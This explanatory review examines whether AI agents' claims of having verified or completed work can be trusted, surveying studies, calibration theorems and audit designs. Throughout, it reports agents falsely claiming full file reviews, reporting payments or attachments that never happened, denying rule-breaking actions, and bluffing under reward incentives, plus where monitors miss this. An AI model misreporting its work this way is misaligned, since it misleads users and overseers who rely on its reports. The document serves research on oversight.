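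These limits are generous, because Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the agent saw a single line that appeared in no other file, even in a search result. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. Agents read every distinctive line in 19.3% of all runs, or about 220. If a complete review means reading the files in full, at most 220 claims were true and at least 409 were false, which lowers the limit to 35%.

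The rule can also be too strict, because it counts a file as untouched if the agent saw only lines that also occur in other files, such as a standard heading. But an agent that saw only those lines could hardly claim to have read the whole file.

The logs showed which files an agent had touched, but a model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged what each report claimed, using the report and a list of touched and untouched files. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed a complete review or had just not mentioned the gap, so they hardly affect the 80.4%. They affect the 47% more, because it depends on the number of explicit claims.

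Repeating the judgment shows that the judge is consistent, not that it is right. Smyth and colleagues don't report comparing its verdicts with human ones on a random sample. They quote clear examples, but they chose those examples for their clarity.

The tasks were also deliberately demanding. Smyth and colleagues developed them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and found that simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce overclaims. The 47% therefore doesn't apply to agents' reports in general. A model asked to read one short contract will probably read it, so its report that it did will probably be true.

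### Why more complete work makes the same claim more believable

In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are extra copies of a model that take on part of the work. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 87% to 97%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 50% to 70%.

The share of reports on incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%, mostly because agents failed to mention that the review was incomplete. Explicit claims of completeness fell from 61% to 50% of incomplete runs.

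Even so, a claim of completeness could be true much more often with subagents. Without subagents, there were 258 complete runs and 207 false claims, so at most 55% of claims of completeness could be true. With subagents, there were 405 complete runs and 98 false claims, which raises the limit to 81%. Most of this increase comes from the agents finishing the job more often. The highest possible likelihood ratio rose only from about 1.7 to 2.0, so the claim itself was still weak evidence that a run was complete.

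Stronger models within a family didn't clearly report their incomplete reviews more accurately either. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may reward reports that look complete because graders can't always tell finished work from a convincing summary. They note that OpenAI reported training models to report when a task was impossible, after its model o3 made false claims about its own actions. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that, and their reports were still misleading in 94% of incomplete runs.

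### Missed defects

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the rate for agents that touched every file. They missed these defects mostly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the evidence and 1.8% when they hadn't. The false claim adds to the harm because it gives the user a reason not to look in the unread files.

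Agents that truthfully reported reading everything still missed many defects. In some cases, the agent seems to have recognized a familiar argument without checking the version in front of it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign off. The runs that approved the proof restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. They also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none.

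A "verified" label on that proof would be false even though the log would show that the model opened the file and saw every line. A log can disprove a model's statement that it read a file, but it can't show that the model compared the contents with its claim.

### False reports of other actions

A report of checking can also be true but leave out what the reader most needs to know. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the agents ran their searches and code, and the numbers they passed on were in the results. But the researchers had altered those results, and the agents often seemed to notice. When two Qwen models used a false result from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of cases for one model and 96% for the other, and often included the correct value.

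Few of these doubts reached the user. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that used a false search or code result contained a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which warned users in about half of the runs where it used a false search result, the figure was 1.5%. An agent that labeled such an answer "verified by running the code" would have correctly reported that it ran the code and what result it got, but the answer would still have been wrong.

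The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea found that agents reported actions that never took place. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to book a flight on a test website. It clicked "Pay" and, without looking at the page again, reported a message confirming the payment, although the payment form was still on the screen. The agent then clicked something else, reported seeing the reservation details, added both flights to a calendar as confirmed, and told the user that the booking was complete.

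In another run, an agent told a new employee by email that the staff handbook was attached. It had attached nothing, and had noted two steps earlier that it wouldn't be able to. A third agent told a customer about internal warnings on the customer's account, then reported that it had not revealed them. Baek and colleagues found these cases by reading a sample of the logs and then searching for similar behavior, so the cases show that such false reports occur but not how often.

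Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, give a rate, but from only ten claims. They looked for ten software fixes that an account on their own multi-agent platform had announced as done, and confirmed six at the stated place. Of the other four, two were in a different file and one was in a file of the right name in another folder. Lei and Lei describe the last failure as not reproducible, since the code was in the stated file after all. They also disclose that a human author operates the account, so the announcements may not be a model's self-reports. The study is better evidence that announcements can give the wrong location than that agents invent fixes.

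### Whether admissions deserve more belief

One reply is that these findings concern claims of success, and that an agent may deserve more belief when it admits a gap in its work. If training rewards reports that look complete, it discourages agents from admitting gaps, so an agent that admits one probably has a reason. People reason similarly about a witness whose testimony damages their own case.

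OverclaimBench can't confirm this, because Smyth and colleagues looked for admissions only in incomplete runs, which is why all 152 came from those runs. They put every run that touched all the files into a single category without having the judge read the report. If some of those agents wrongly reported leaving files unread, the study would not have recorded it.

If 17 of the 366 complete runs had contained a false admission, only 90% of admissions would have been true. If admissions had been as common in complete runs as in incomplete ones, about 72 would have been false and 68% would have been true. Since 68% of all runs were incomplete, an admission would then not have helped a reader tell whether a run was complete. Equal rates seem unlikely, but the published figures don't rule them out.

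Models sometimes understate what they know or can do. A general remark that some files may need further review could be a habit of phrasing, like the stock denials of consciousness. Specific admissions are more persuasive. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap. The log showed that it had opened all 74.

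A model's admission that it didn't check everything is also not evidence that the rest of its report is reliable. In an infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 disclosed that it had only run searches over certain groups of files, and every file it hadn't opened was in those groups. But it had opened the file with the disabled fraud alarm and still didn't report the defect.

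## Why a self-report cannot establish its own reliability

Smyth and colleagues needed run logs to find out which agents had reviewed every file, because an agent can write "I read all 221 files" whether or not it did. Better training might make such reports true more often, but a reader would still need evidence other than the reports to confirm the improvement.

### The same reports from a good model and a useless one

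Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about contracts and states 90% confidence every time. If 900 of the answers are right, the model is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. If none are right, its ECE is 0.9. Someone who has only the questions, the answers and the stated confidence sees the same data in both cases, so any method of estimating the ECE from that data gives the same result. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.45, which is off by 0.45 in either case.

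Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, presents this argument as a theorem. Let V be any estimate of the ECE that uses no ground truth, and let G be the ECE in the bad case. Since V is the same in both cases:

|V − 0| + |V − G| ≥ G

The two errors add up to at least G, so at least one of them is G ÷ 2 or more. Wang takes G to be 1 and concludes that any such estimate can be wrong by at least one half.

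A guaranteed error of one half is too high for most models. An ECE of 1 is possible only if stated confidence is always 100% and the answers are always wrong, or stated confidence is always 0% and the answers are always right. At a stated confidence of p, the gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed the larger of p and 1 − p, so the guaranteed error is 0.45 if stated confidence is always 90% and 0.25 if it is always 50%. Wang's full proof uses a gap of 1 at a high but not extreme confidence, which would require an accuracy above 100%. The argument still holds with the smaller figures.

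ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's average stated probability for the 87 open conjectures was 61.7%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) would have been 0.617 if it had solved none of them, and could have been close to 0 if it was well calibrated. Any estimate of the ECE based only on the 87 stated probabilities would have been off by about 0.31 or more in at least one of those cases. The actual ECE, 0.513, became known only after the attempts were checked in Lean.

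A model's stated confidence levels also can't show how well they discriminate between right and wrong answers. A model that states 95% for half its answers and 55% for the rest has an AUROC of 1 if only the 95% answers are all right, and 0 if only the 55% answers are.

### What the theorem covers

Wang's result applies to anything a model produces, including its written reasoning and repeated samples of its answers. It also applies to an outside judge, however capable, that sees only the questions and answers. Even if such a judge happens to know that the notice period is 90 days, the firm has a second opinion whose accuracy it doesn't know either. *Metric Match* (2026) addresses this problem for AI judges and explains that calculating a judge's reliability exactly takes human labels for the whole data set, which is the work the judge was supposed to save.

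The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that self-reports are uninformative in practice. Wang goes too far in writing that self-evaluation provides "zero information" about calibration. When Wang tested three models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, their confidence tracked their accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95, but measuring this required the answer key.

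Wang also reports that confidence mostly had no significant correlation with the size of the calibration gap, and presents this as support for the theorem. The support is weak, because Wang calculated the correlations across only a few confidence bands, where even a fairly strong relationship can fail to reach significance. A worst-case theorem also doesn't imply anything about the typical model.

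### Assumptions that make an estimate possible

Calibration can sometimes be estimated without ground truth if other information rules out some of the possibilities. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows how to estimate it from several reviewers who all make mistakes.

One reviewer is generally not enough to establish how reliable a model's answers are. If the reviewer passes 80% of the answers, perhaps 80% are right and the reviewer makes no mistakes, or 60% are right and the reviewer passes all of those plus half of the wrong ones.

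With two reviewers, the firm can split the answers into a high-confidence group and a low-confidence group. In each group it counts how often the first reviewer passes an answer, how often the second does, and how often both do, which gives six known numbers. There are also six unknowns: the share of right answers in each group and, for each reviewer, the chance of passing a right answer and the chance of passing a wrong one. Hanada and Futami prove that the known numbers determine the unknowns.

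This doesn't contradict Wang, because the method relies on assumptions that exclude Wang's worst case. Each reviewer must be more likely to pass right answers than wrong ones, the two groups must differ in their share of right answers, and a reviewer's error rates must not depend on the model's confidence. The reviewers' mistakes must also be unrelated, which is doubtful if both reviewers are language models. The firm has six equations and six unknowns, so it has no data left over to test these assumptions.

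In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) used logic to estimate the accuracy of classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) without any correct answers to check against. They relied on the ideas that classifiers that agree are more likely to be right, and that if their outputs contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. On four data sets, the estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy.

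Contradictory reports can show that a model is unreliable, without any assumption about how accurate the classifiers are. If a model marks both "the notice period is 60 days" and "the notice period is 90 days" as verified for the same contract and date, a reader knows without opening the contract that at least one label is false. Consistent reports don't establish reliability, since a model can be consistently wrong.

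An AI judge can also reduce the number of known correct answers needed to evaluate a model. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than that model can't reduce it by more than half.

### Mason and Anand's theorems

Mason and Anand found that their small models were most confident about invented things. They also offer two proofs that one can't tell from text alone whether a model is honest. They define an honest model as one that nearly always answers correctly when there is a right answer and nearly always declines when there isn't.

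Their first theorem concerns a model that receives only the question, such as "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model reports the conclusion in a possible world where the study exists and declines to answer in one where it doesn't. The model receives the same question in both worlds, so its chance of giving each response is the same in both. If being honest "nearly always" means 90% of the time, the model would have to report the conclusion 90% of the time and decline 90% of the time, which is impossible.

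The proof is valid, but it assumes the model is the same in both worlds. A model's training text comes from the world it is in. If Dr. Yamamoto's study existed, papers might cite it, and a model trained on those papers would differ from one trained without them. Mason and Anand's own results suggest that models do pick up such differences. On five further models, some very large, token entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.88. Some of that separation may come from the wording of the questions, but a model with no information about which questions had answers could not have separated them.

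The theorem does apply when the training text contains nothing relevant. For example, a model asked about the notice period in a private supply contract it has not read is equally likely to answer "60 days" whether the contract requires 60 days' notice, requires 90 or has no notice clause. Giving the model the contract removes the problem in principle, because its answer can then depend on the contract's terms.

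Mason and Anand's second theorem is about models that can look things up. They assume a supervisor who rewards the model's answers but has limited resources for checking each one, and an invented answer that would take more than those resources to check, whether it is true or false. The supervisor sees the same thing in both cases and gives the same reward, so the reward can't teach the model to give the answer when it is true and decline when it is false.

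The weakest assumption is that the supervisor can never carry out the check. Many fabricated claims are easy to expose. Mason and Anand themselves added a lookup to see whether cited sources existed, and with enough budget to check 30% of outputs, it raised the share of acceptable outputs from 90.2% to 91.8%. A supervisor could also save its budget to thoroughly check a few answers that are harder to verify. Even occasional checks would make the average reward for a true answer differ from the average reward for a false one.

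The theorem's scope is also unclear. It is about what a model can learn from rewards, but Mason and Anand say they are concerned with supervision after training, and they exclude training data that people prepare with plenty of time and full information.

The proof also has a gap when the model can look things up, because it then sees different documents in the two worlds. Even if the supervisor can't check the Yamamoto answer, the model might have learned from easier questions to decline when the documents contain nothing relevant, and it might do the same here.

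*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows why training a model on correct labels does not guarantee that it will report the truth. In the paper's example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. The model might learn to report whether code is correct, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. Both would score perfectly in training, and they would differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. As in the earlier argument from identical observations, the training results cannot show which one the model has learned.

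Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method doesn't favor any one of the models that perform equally well in training, it may produce the one that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, a model that earns the highest possible reward in every situation must imitate them. No real model is that capable, and real training methods may well favor one kind of model over the other. The proof shows that good feedback on a model's behavior can't rule out that the model is imitating the evaluator, but not how likely this is.

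Mason and Anand also prove that adding judges doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passed on. For example, three models could approve the contract answer in turn without any of them opening the contract. The proof doesn't cover judges who go back to the original material.

### When a label decides whether an answer is accepted

The reports discussed so far stay the same whatever the truth is. They may also become less accurate if people reward models for particular reports. Suppose a firm accepts every claim marked "verified" and sends the rest back, and the developer uses those decisions to train the model. Training then rewards the model for writing "verified" whether or not it checked anything.

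Training can also make a model overstate its confidence without anyone intending it. Developers often train a model with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that all the reward models it tested gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, though some did so more than others. A developer's deliberate choice of reward scheme also affects stated confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* found that when a scheme favored overconfidence or underconfidence, models tended to become biased in that direction.

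Checking some of the labels changes the incentive. Suppose a model gains g from a false "verified" label that nobody catches, loses c if someone catches it, and gets zero for an honest label. If someone checks a share q of the labels, a false one has an expected reward of:

(1 − q)g − qc

This is negative, so that honest labeling pays, when:

q > g ÷ (g + c)

If the loss equals the gain, the firm has to check more than half the labels. If the loss is nine times the gain, checking just over 10% is enough.

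The formula assumes that checking a false label always exposes it. If checks catch only half of false labels, the checking rate has to double, to 20% in the second case. Honest work may also take more effort. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) accounts for this effort, although its published inequality swaps the effort terms for honest and false reports. If the effort of reading the contract is equivalent to half of g for the model, the required checking rate rises from 10% to 15%.

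If the firm checks only claims marked "inferred" or "unknown", it will never catch a false "verified" label. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied a similar problem, in which a model reports how much each factor influenced its answer and the checks concentrate on the factors it names. The model can then avoid a check by leaving a factor out. Spending 10% of the checking budget without regard to the report made truthful reporting more rewarding than reporting nothing in almost all the cases tested. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) sets a separate checking rate for each kind of report. A firm could do the same and check "verified" labels most often, because a model gains the most from a false one.

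Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested how small open models respond to such incentives. In one task, a model saw a short program and had to call it correct or buggy. Answering "correct" earned a reward of b with no check, while "buggy" earned r only if the model also gave an input on which the program failed. A model that falsely called a buggy program "correct" therefore always received b.

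If a model's inputs expose the bug with probability p, an honest attempt has an expected reward of pr, which is higher than the reward for bluffing, b, when pr is greater than b. For one of the models, p was 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven settings, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. No run collapsed if honesty had the higher expected reward at the start. Most runs in which bluffing had the higher expected reward collapsed, though some just below the threshold recovered.

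Those recoveries depended on real checks. Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded some models' honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start as for models with real checks. In nine matched pairs where bluffing earned more reward, all nine models with random rewards collapsed. Of the nine with real checks, five bluffed more at first but then recovered, giving the honest verdict at least 60% of the time by the end. The checks rewarded models for getting better at finding evidence, so honesty gradually earned more reward.

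Larger rewards for honesty didn't always help. When pr was three times b, the two code models learned to label about half of the correct programs as buggy.

The logic puzzles also showed that a model can hold information its verdict doesn't reflect. Before the reward training, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a classifier on one model's internal activity. The classifier still separated the two kinds of puzzle in ten models that later collapsed, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, even though those models gave the same verdict on nearly every puzzle.

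These results matter mostly to developers, since g and c are rewards in training. A firm that rents a finished model can catch false labels but usually can't penalize the model for them, so its checks won't make later labels more honest unless the developer trains on the results.

### What a good track record costs

Even without a theorem, a firm can reasonably rely on a label that has proved right every time, but such a record consists of outside checks. A list of 300 "verified" labels that nobody compared with a contract doesn't show how often the model was right.

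A useful record takes a fair number of checks. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen claims is (1 − e)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the firm needs that chance to be at most 5% when e is 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that works is 299. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the error rate.

| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed if none finds an error | Checks needed if one finds an error |
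|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

At two minutes per contract, 299 checks take about ten hours, and a label that is good enough may still fail. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, there is only a 22% chance that 299 checks will find no errors. These figures assume that the checker catches every error. If the checker misses half of them, the firm needs 598 checks that find no errors.

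Testing calibration usually takes more checks. In Wang's formula, the number of checks grows with the error rate divided by the cube of the precision required. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, measuring the expected calibration error (ECE) to within two percentage points would take around 12,500 checks. If the firm can choose which confidence levels to test, the precision is squared instead of cubed, and the number falls to around 250. Both figures are rough because the formula leaves out constants.

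The record also stops applying when conditions change. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that nobody can estimate a model's accuracy on a new kind of data without either correct answers from that data or assumptions about how it differs from the old. The new documents alone are not enough, because the same documents may be compatible with different right answers and so with different error rates. A firm that moves on to a new kind of contract therefore has to check some of those too, and it has to check again when it changes the model or the way it asks.

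A label's accuracy can drift even without an obvious change. Wang suggests dividing the error a firm can tolerate by the rate of drift to estimate how long a test remains valid. If the firm can tolerate a change of two percentage points and accuracy drifts by half a point a month, the test remains valid for four months. But the firm would need further checks to measure the drift.

A firm that replaced its model three times a year would spend about thirty hours a year testing one label on one kind of contract. That is little work for a firm with 20,000 contracts, but a firm with 200 could check every one in less than seven hours and wouldn't need the label.

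## How an independent source classifies claims, and where independence fails

An independent classifier is a program, another model or a person that labels each claim using evidence the claim's author did not control. If a firm has to check a model's labels against the contracts anyway, whoever does the checking could assign the labels instead. A second language model is often less independent than it seems.

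### One paragraph, claim by claim

Suppose the model answers the question about the supply contract like this:

> I read all three files. Under clause 14, either party can end the contract on 60 days' notice, which has to go to the supplier's Dublin office. The 2024 amendment doesn't change the notice period. Leaving now is unlikely to damage your relationship with the supplier.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual way to check such a text: split it into small claims, retrieve evidence for each one, compare the two, and combine the verdicts. In this invented case, the results might be:

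| Claim | What would settle it | What the classifier finds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model read all three files | A record of file access kept by the software that runs the model | The model never opened the amendment | False |
| Clause 14 sets 60 days' notice | The signed contract | Clause 14 says 60 days | Verified |
| Notice has to go to the Dublin office | The contract and the company register | The contract says "registered office", and the register gives a Dublin address | Inferred |
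| The amendment doesn't change the notice period | The amendment | It refers to a schedule of changes that isn't in the folder | Unknown |
| Leaving is unlikely to damage the relationship | Nothing available today | Nothing | Unknown |

The classifier takes the contract from the firm's own files, not from a passage quoted in the answer, because the model chose that passage. For the same reason, it doesn't use the model's account of which files the model opened.

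"Verified" now means that the claim passed an outside check, whether or not the model itself checked it. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* cites a 2025 finding by Wallat and colleagues that up to 57% of citations in the systems they studied were added afterward to support statements the model had not taken from the cited source.

Splitting can also mislead the reader. The second row is correct about clause 14, but the firm wants to know which notice period applies today, and that depends on the amendment. A manager who saw only the "verified" label might still send the letter on the wrong date. Claims lost in the splitting never get a label. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a system for auditing legal answers, acknowledges that its human validation could not detect such losses, because the annotators saw only the claims the system had already split.

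Comparing a claim with its source may take several steps. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a function, is a finite sum, with a link to an online calculus textbook. A program can confirm that the link works, but a person or a model has to read the page to find that the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum.

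*Stick to What You Know* (2026) excludes claims that its checker marks "Not known" when calculating the share of supported claims. An answer with one supported claim and nine unknown ones would therefore score 100%. A firm deciding whether to rely on the answer also needs to see how many claims were unknown.

There are four main designs for such a classifier, and they differ greatly in cost.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Cost |
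|---|---|---|---|
| Signed records of tool calls | The answer and a record of what each tool returned | A match or mismatch for each claim about the tools' results | Milliseconds per answer |
| Fixed rules | The claim and data in a known format | A pass, a fail or no verdict | Very little per claim, once someone has written the rules |
| A second model | The claim and its source | A judgment on whether the source supports the claim | At least one more model call |
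| Human review | The claim, its source and anything else the reviewer finds | A judgment with reasons | Minutes to hours per claim |

### Signed records of tool calls

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, from March 2026, describes a system called NabaOS in which the software around the model runs every tool. After each call, the software writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and some key facts from the output. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge a receipt for a search that never happened.

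The model then writes its answer and tags each claim with the receipt it relies on and one of six categories, which the paper adapts from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. The categories include direct tool output, inference, absence ("there were no emails") and no evidence. A program compares the claims with the receipts. If the model reports five emails from Alice and the receipt records three, the program flags the claim. For an inference, the program checks that the supporting facts appear in the receipts, but not that the conclusion follows from them.

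The test used 1,800 simulated answers, 1,200 of them with planted errors of six types.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| A source the model never fetched | 78.4% |

The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but each error type had the same number of errors, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates, which is 87%. The program also flagged 4% of the answers without errors. At those rates, 96% of good answers and 13% of bad ones pass, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 7. That is far better than the 1.33 for the model's own label in the invented example at the start, and the check takes less than 15 milliseconds.

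Real errors may be subtler than planted ones. For example, a paraphrase can distort a tool's output without changing any count or fact on the receipt. The system also relies on self-reports in one place, because if a model tags a guess as tool output, the program can check it only with a rough comparison. Depending on the model, 8% to 15% of answers had no usable tags, and the system treats the whole of each such answer as having no evidence.

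The published design also has a gap. The paper states that the signature protects the number of results, but its formula covers only the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the time, and coded summaries of the input and output. Someone who could edit stored receipts could change the count without invalidating the signature, and the checker would catch the change only by recomputing the count from the original output.

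For the contract answer, receipts would show that the claim to have read all three files is false. They could also show that the words "60 days" came from clause 14, but not that 60 days is the notice period in force.

### Fixed rules

Rules work best when a program can read the evidence directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of checking whether AI agents had completed computer tasks. Hard-coded checks, which read the application's exact state, matched the human verdict on 113 of 120 tasks. A model judge with the same checklist matched it on 95, partly because some failed runs looked right on the screen.

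A badly chosen rule can miss most of the errors it is meant to catch. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied the numbers in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A rule that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

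Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that uses the words around a number to work out which result the number should match. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified (92%). But it certified only 23% of all claims, and the annotators could also trace most of the claims it didn't certify (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A firm that read "not verified" as "false" would reject more traceable claims than untraceable ones.

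Another common rule is to require two sources. Suppose each source is wrong on a given point 5% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong at most 0.25% of the time. If the second source copied the first, both will be wrong 5% of the time and the rule adds nothing. For example, whoever wrote the supplier's summary of the signed contract probably worked from the contract, so the two are probably not independent sources. A program that counts sources usually can't tell where each one got its information.

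### Declared and grounded confidence

*The Knowledge Layer Model*, published in October 2026 by Ozturk and Aydiner, specifies the record that should accompany an AI system's answer. It separates declared confidence, which the system states, from grounded confidence, which a program computes from the recorded evidence. The record also shows the gap between the two, such as 50 points when declared confidence is 90% and grounded confidence is 40%. When the program can't compute part of the score, the record must indicate this and include a reason instead of a zero or a default value.

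The program then applies fixed rules to the scores, in a set order, to choose a label. A claim with almost no evidence is labelled "speculative", one whose sources conflict is "contested", and one with old evidence is "outdated". The best label, "stable", requires grounded confidence of at least 0.65 and high scores for evidence and coherence.

Unlike the label above it, "probable" can depend on the confidence the system declares. A claim is "probable" if its grounded confidence is at least 0.55, or if its evidence score is at least 0.35 and its declared confidence is at least 0.45. Suppose a claim has an evidence score of 0.40 and grounded confidence of 0.50, and none of the earlier rules apply. With the same evidence, it is labeled "uncertain" if the system declares 40% confidence and "probable" if it declares 90%.

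Ozturk and Aydiner work for the company that develops the system they tested, but they report its failures at length. *The Knowledge Layer Model* describes a score that measured how many words a claim shared with its source. Claims that the source contradicted scored higher on average (0.89) than claims it supported (0.78). In more than 99% of comparisons, contradicted claims also scored higher than claims the source didn't mention. A contradicted claim can score high because "90 days' notice", for example, shares nearly all its words with a clause that says "60 days' notice".

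A second program looked for contradictions in numbers, dates, names and negations. On constructed examples, it caught 52 of 59 contradicted claims and wrongly flagged 3 of 26 supported ones, a likelihood ratio of almost 8. On answers from a live model, it caught 19 of 59 invented answers and flagged 34 of 137 clean ones, a ratio of 1.3. Testing only on constructed examples would have greatly overstated how reliable the program was on live answers.

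In 118 of the 221 cases where the system had selected a document containing the answer, it also cut the answer from the text before it reached the model. A repair kept the answer in all 221 cases, though Ozturk and Aydiner did not show that the model's answers improved. A log of selected documents would be the same before and after the repair, so a classifier needs a record of the text that reached the model.

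Ozturk and Aydiner ran six checks on one record from the live system. The record passed one check and failed three, and the other two produced no measurement. Ozturk and Aydiner have not yet completed a study in which people judge whether the evidence supports the claims, so it is unknown whether grounded confidence predicts correctness better than declared confidence does.

### A second model that reads the source

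Language models can compare a claim with a source even when the wording differs completely, which is hard to do with rules. But they tend to judge support more leniently than people do. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked whether cited sources fully supported a claim, and a model evaluator agreed with them 69% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements, the model found full support where the researcher did not.

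Finer labels are even harder to assign. The auditing model in *GANDR* sorted legal claims into supported, partly supported, unsupported and miscited, and gave the same label as two law-trained annotators 45.8% of the time. The sample had equal numbers of each label, so difficult cases were more common than in ordinary answers. The model and the annotators often agreed that something was wrong with a claim but disagreed about what.

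Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave a model the same evidence as their strict program. The model traced more of the good claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The researchers recommend using the model and the program together.

Results were much better in *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), where two judges from different model families compared what a banking agent told customers with what it had done. The judges agreed with each other in 98.4% of cases and, more importantly, agreed closely with a person who worked without seeing their verdicts (kappas of 0.81 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The agent rarely claimed to have done something it hadn't, but in 26.1% of the cases where it broke a rule, both judges found that its message denied the action it had taken. A check for invented actions alone would have missed these denials.

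### Human review

People classify difficult claims poorly when they have to start from scratch. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with doctoral-level training to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the others, and planted an error in four out of five of these. The specialists labeled only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, even though their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

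The specialists did far better as auditors. AI agents proposed labels and gave evidence, and the specialists decided whether each proposed label was better than the existing one. After four rounds, the specialists were right on 90.9% of the test claims. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the same claims again.

People also make errors on easier tasks. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an expert who rechecked 30 agent runs that looked like clear successes and found that 8 had failed. In one of those 8, the agent had to find an item pictured in a desktop screenshot but chose one pictured in a phone screenshot.

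### What independence requires

A classifier is independent only if it did not write the answer, uses different evidence, has not seen the first label and has no stake in the result. Suppose the firm pastes the contract answer, its labels and the clause it quotes into a second model and asks whether the answer is right. The second model did not write the answer, but its only evidence is the clause the first model chose, its input includes the label "verified", and it may favor answers that resemble its own.

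Access to different evidence may matter most for a source's independence. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-service agent and planted faults in its work, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. But its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from faultless ones. It flagged the matching faultless runs exactly as often, because it was reading the same text in both cases.

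When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. It was still bad at checking the reply. Mohammadi added four invented promises to replies, and the model caught one every time but the other three only once in 42 attempts. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged every clean run, so a checker needs the ability to use the evidence as well as access to it.

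Smyth and colleagues gave their judge a list of opened files, so it didn't have to rely on an agent's tone, which can mislead a judge badly. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five models as judges of customer-service agents that sometimes reported a refund or booking that didn't exist. No combination of judge and instructions had an AUROC above 0.65, even when the judge had the full specification of the task. Judges rated a run as more complete when the agent closed with confident language, whatever had happened. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

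Other evidence suggests that models share biases beyond a preference for confident endings. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behavior. Model judges' ratings of that behavior tended to match the self-descriptions in a way that human ratings did not. A firm that used a model judge to validate another model's self-report might therefore find agreement that a human reviewer would not.

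The auditors in *DeepFact* first judged the claims alone, then did better after seeing an agent's verdict and the evidence the agent had to supply. Their improvement doesn't seem to be a reason to show a reviewer the first label by itself, because the word "verified" comes with no evidence to weigh. A sensible compromise is to have the reviewer record a verdict first and then look at the other side's evidence.

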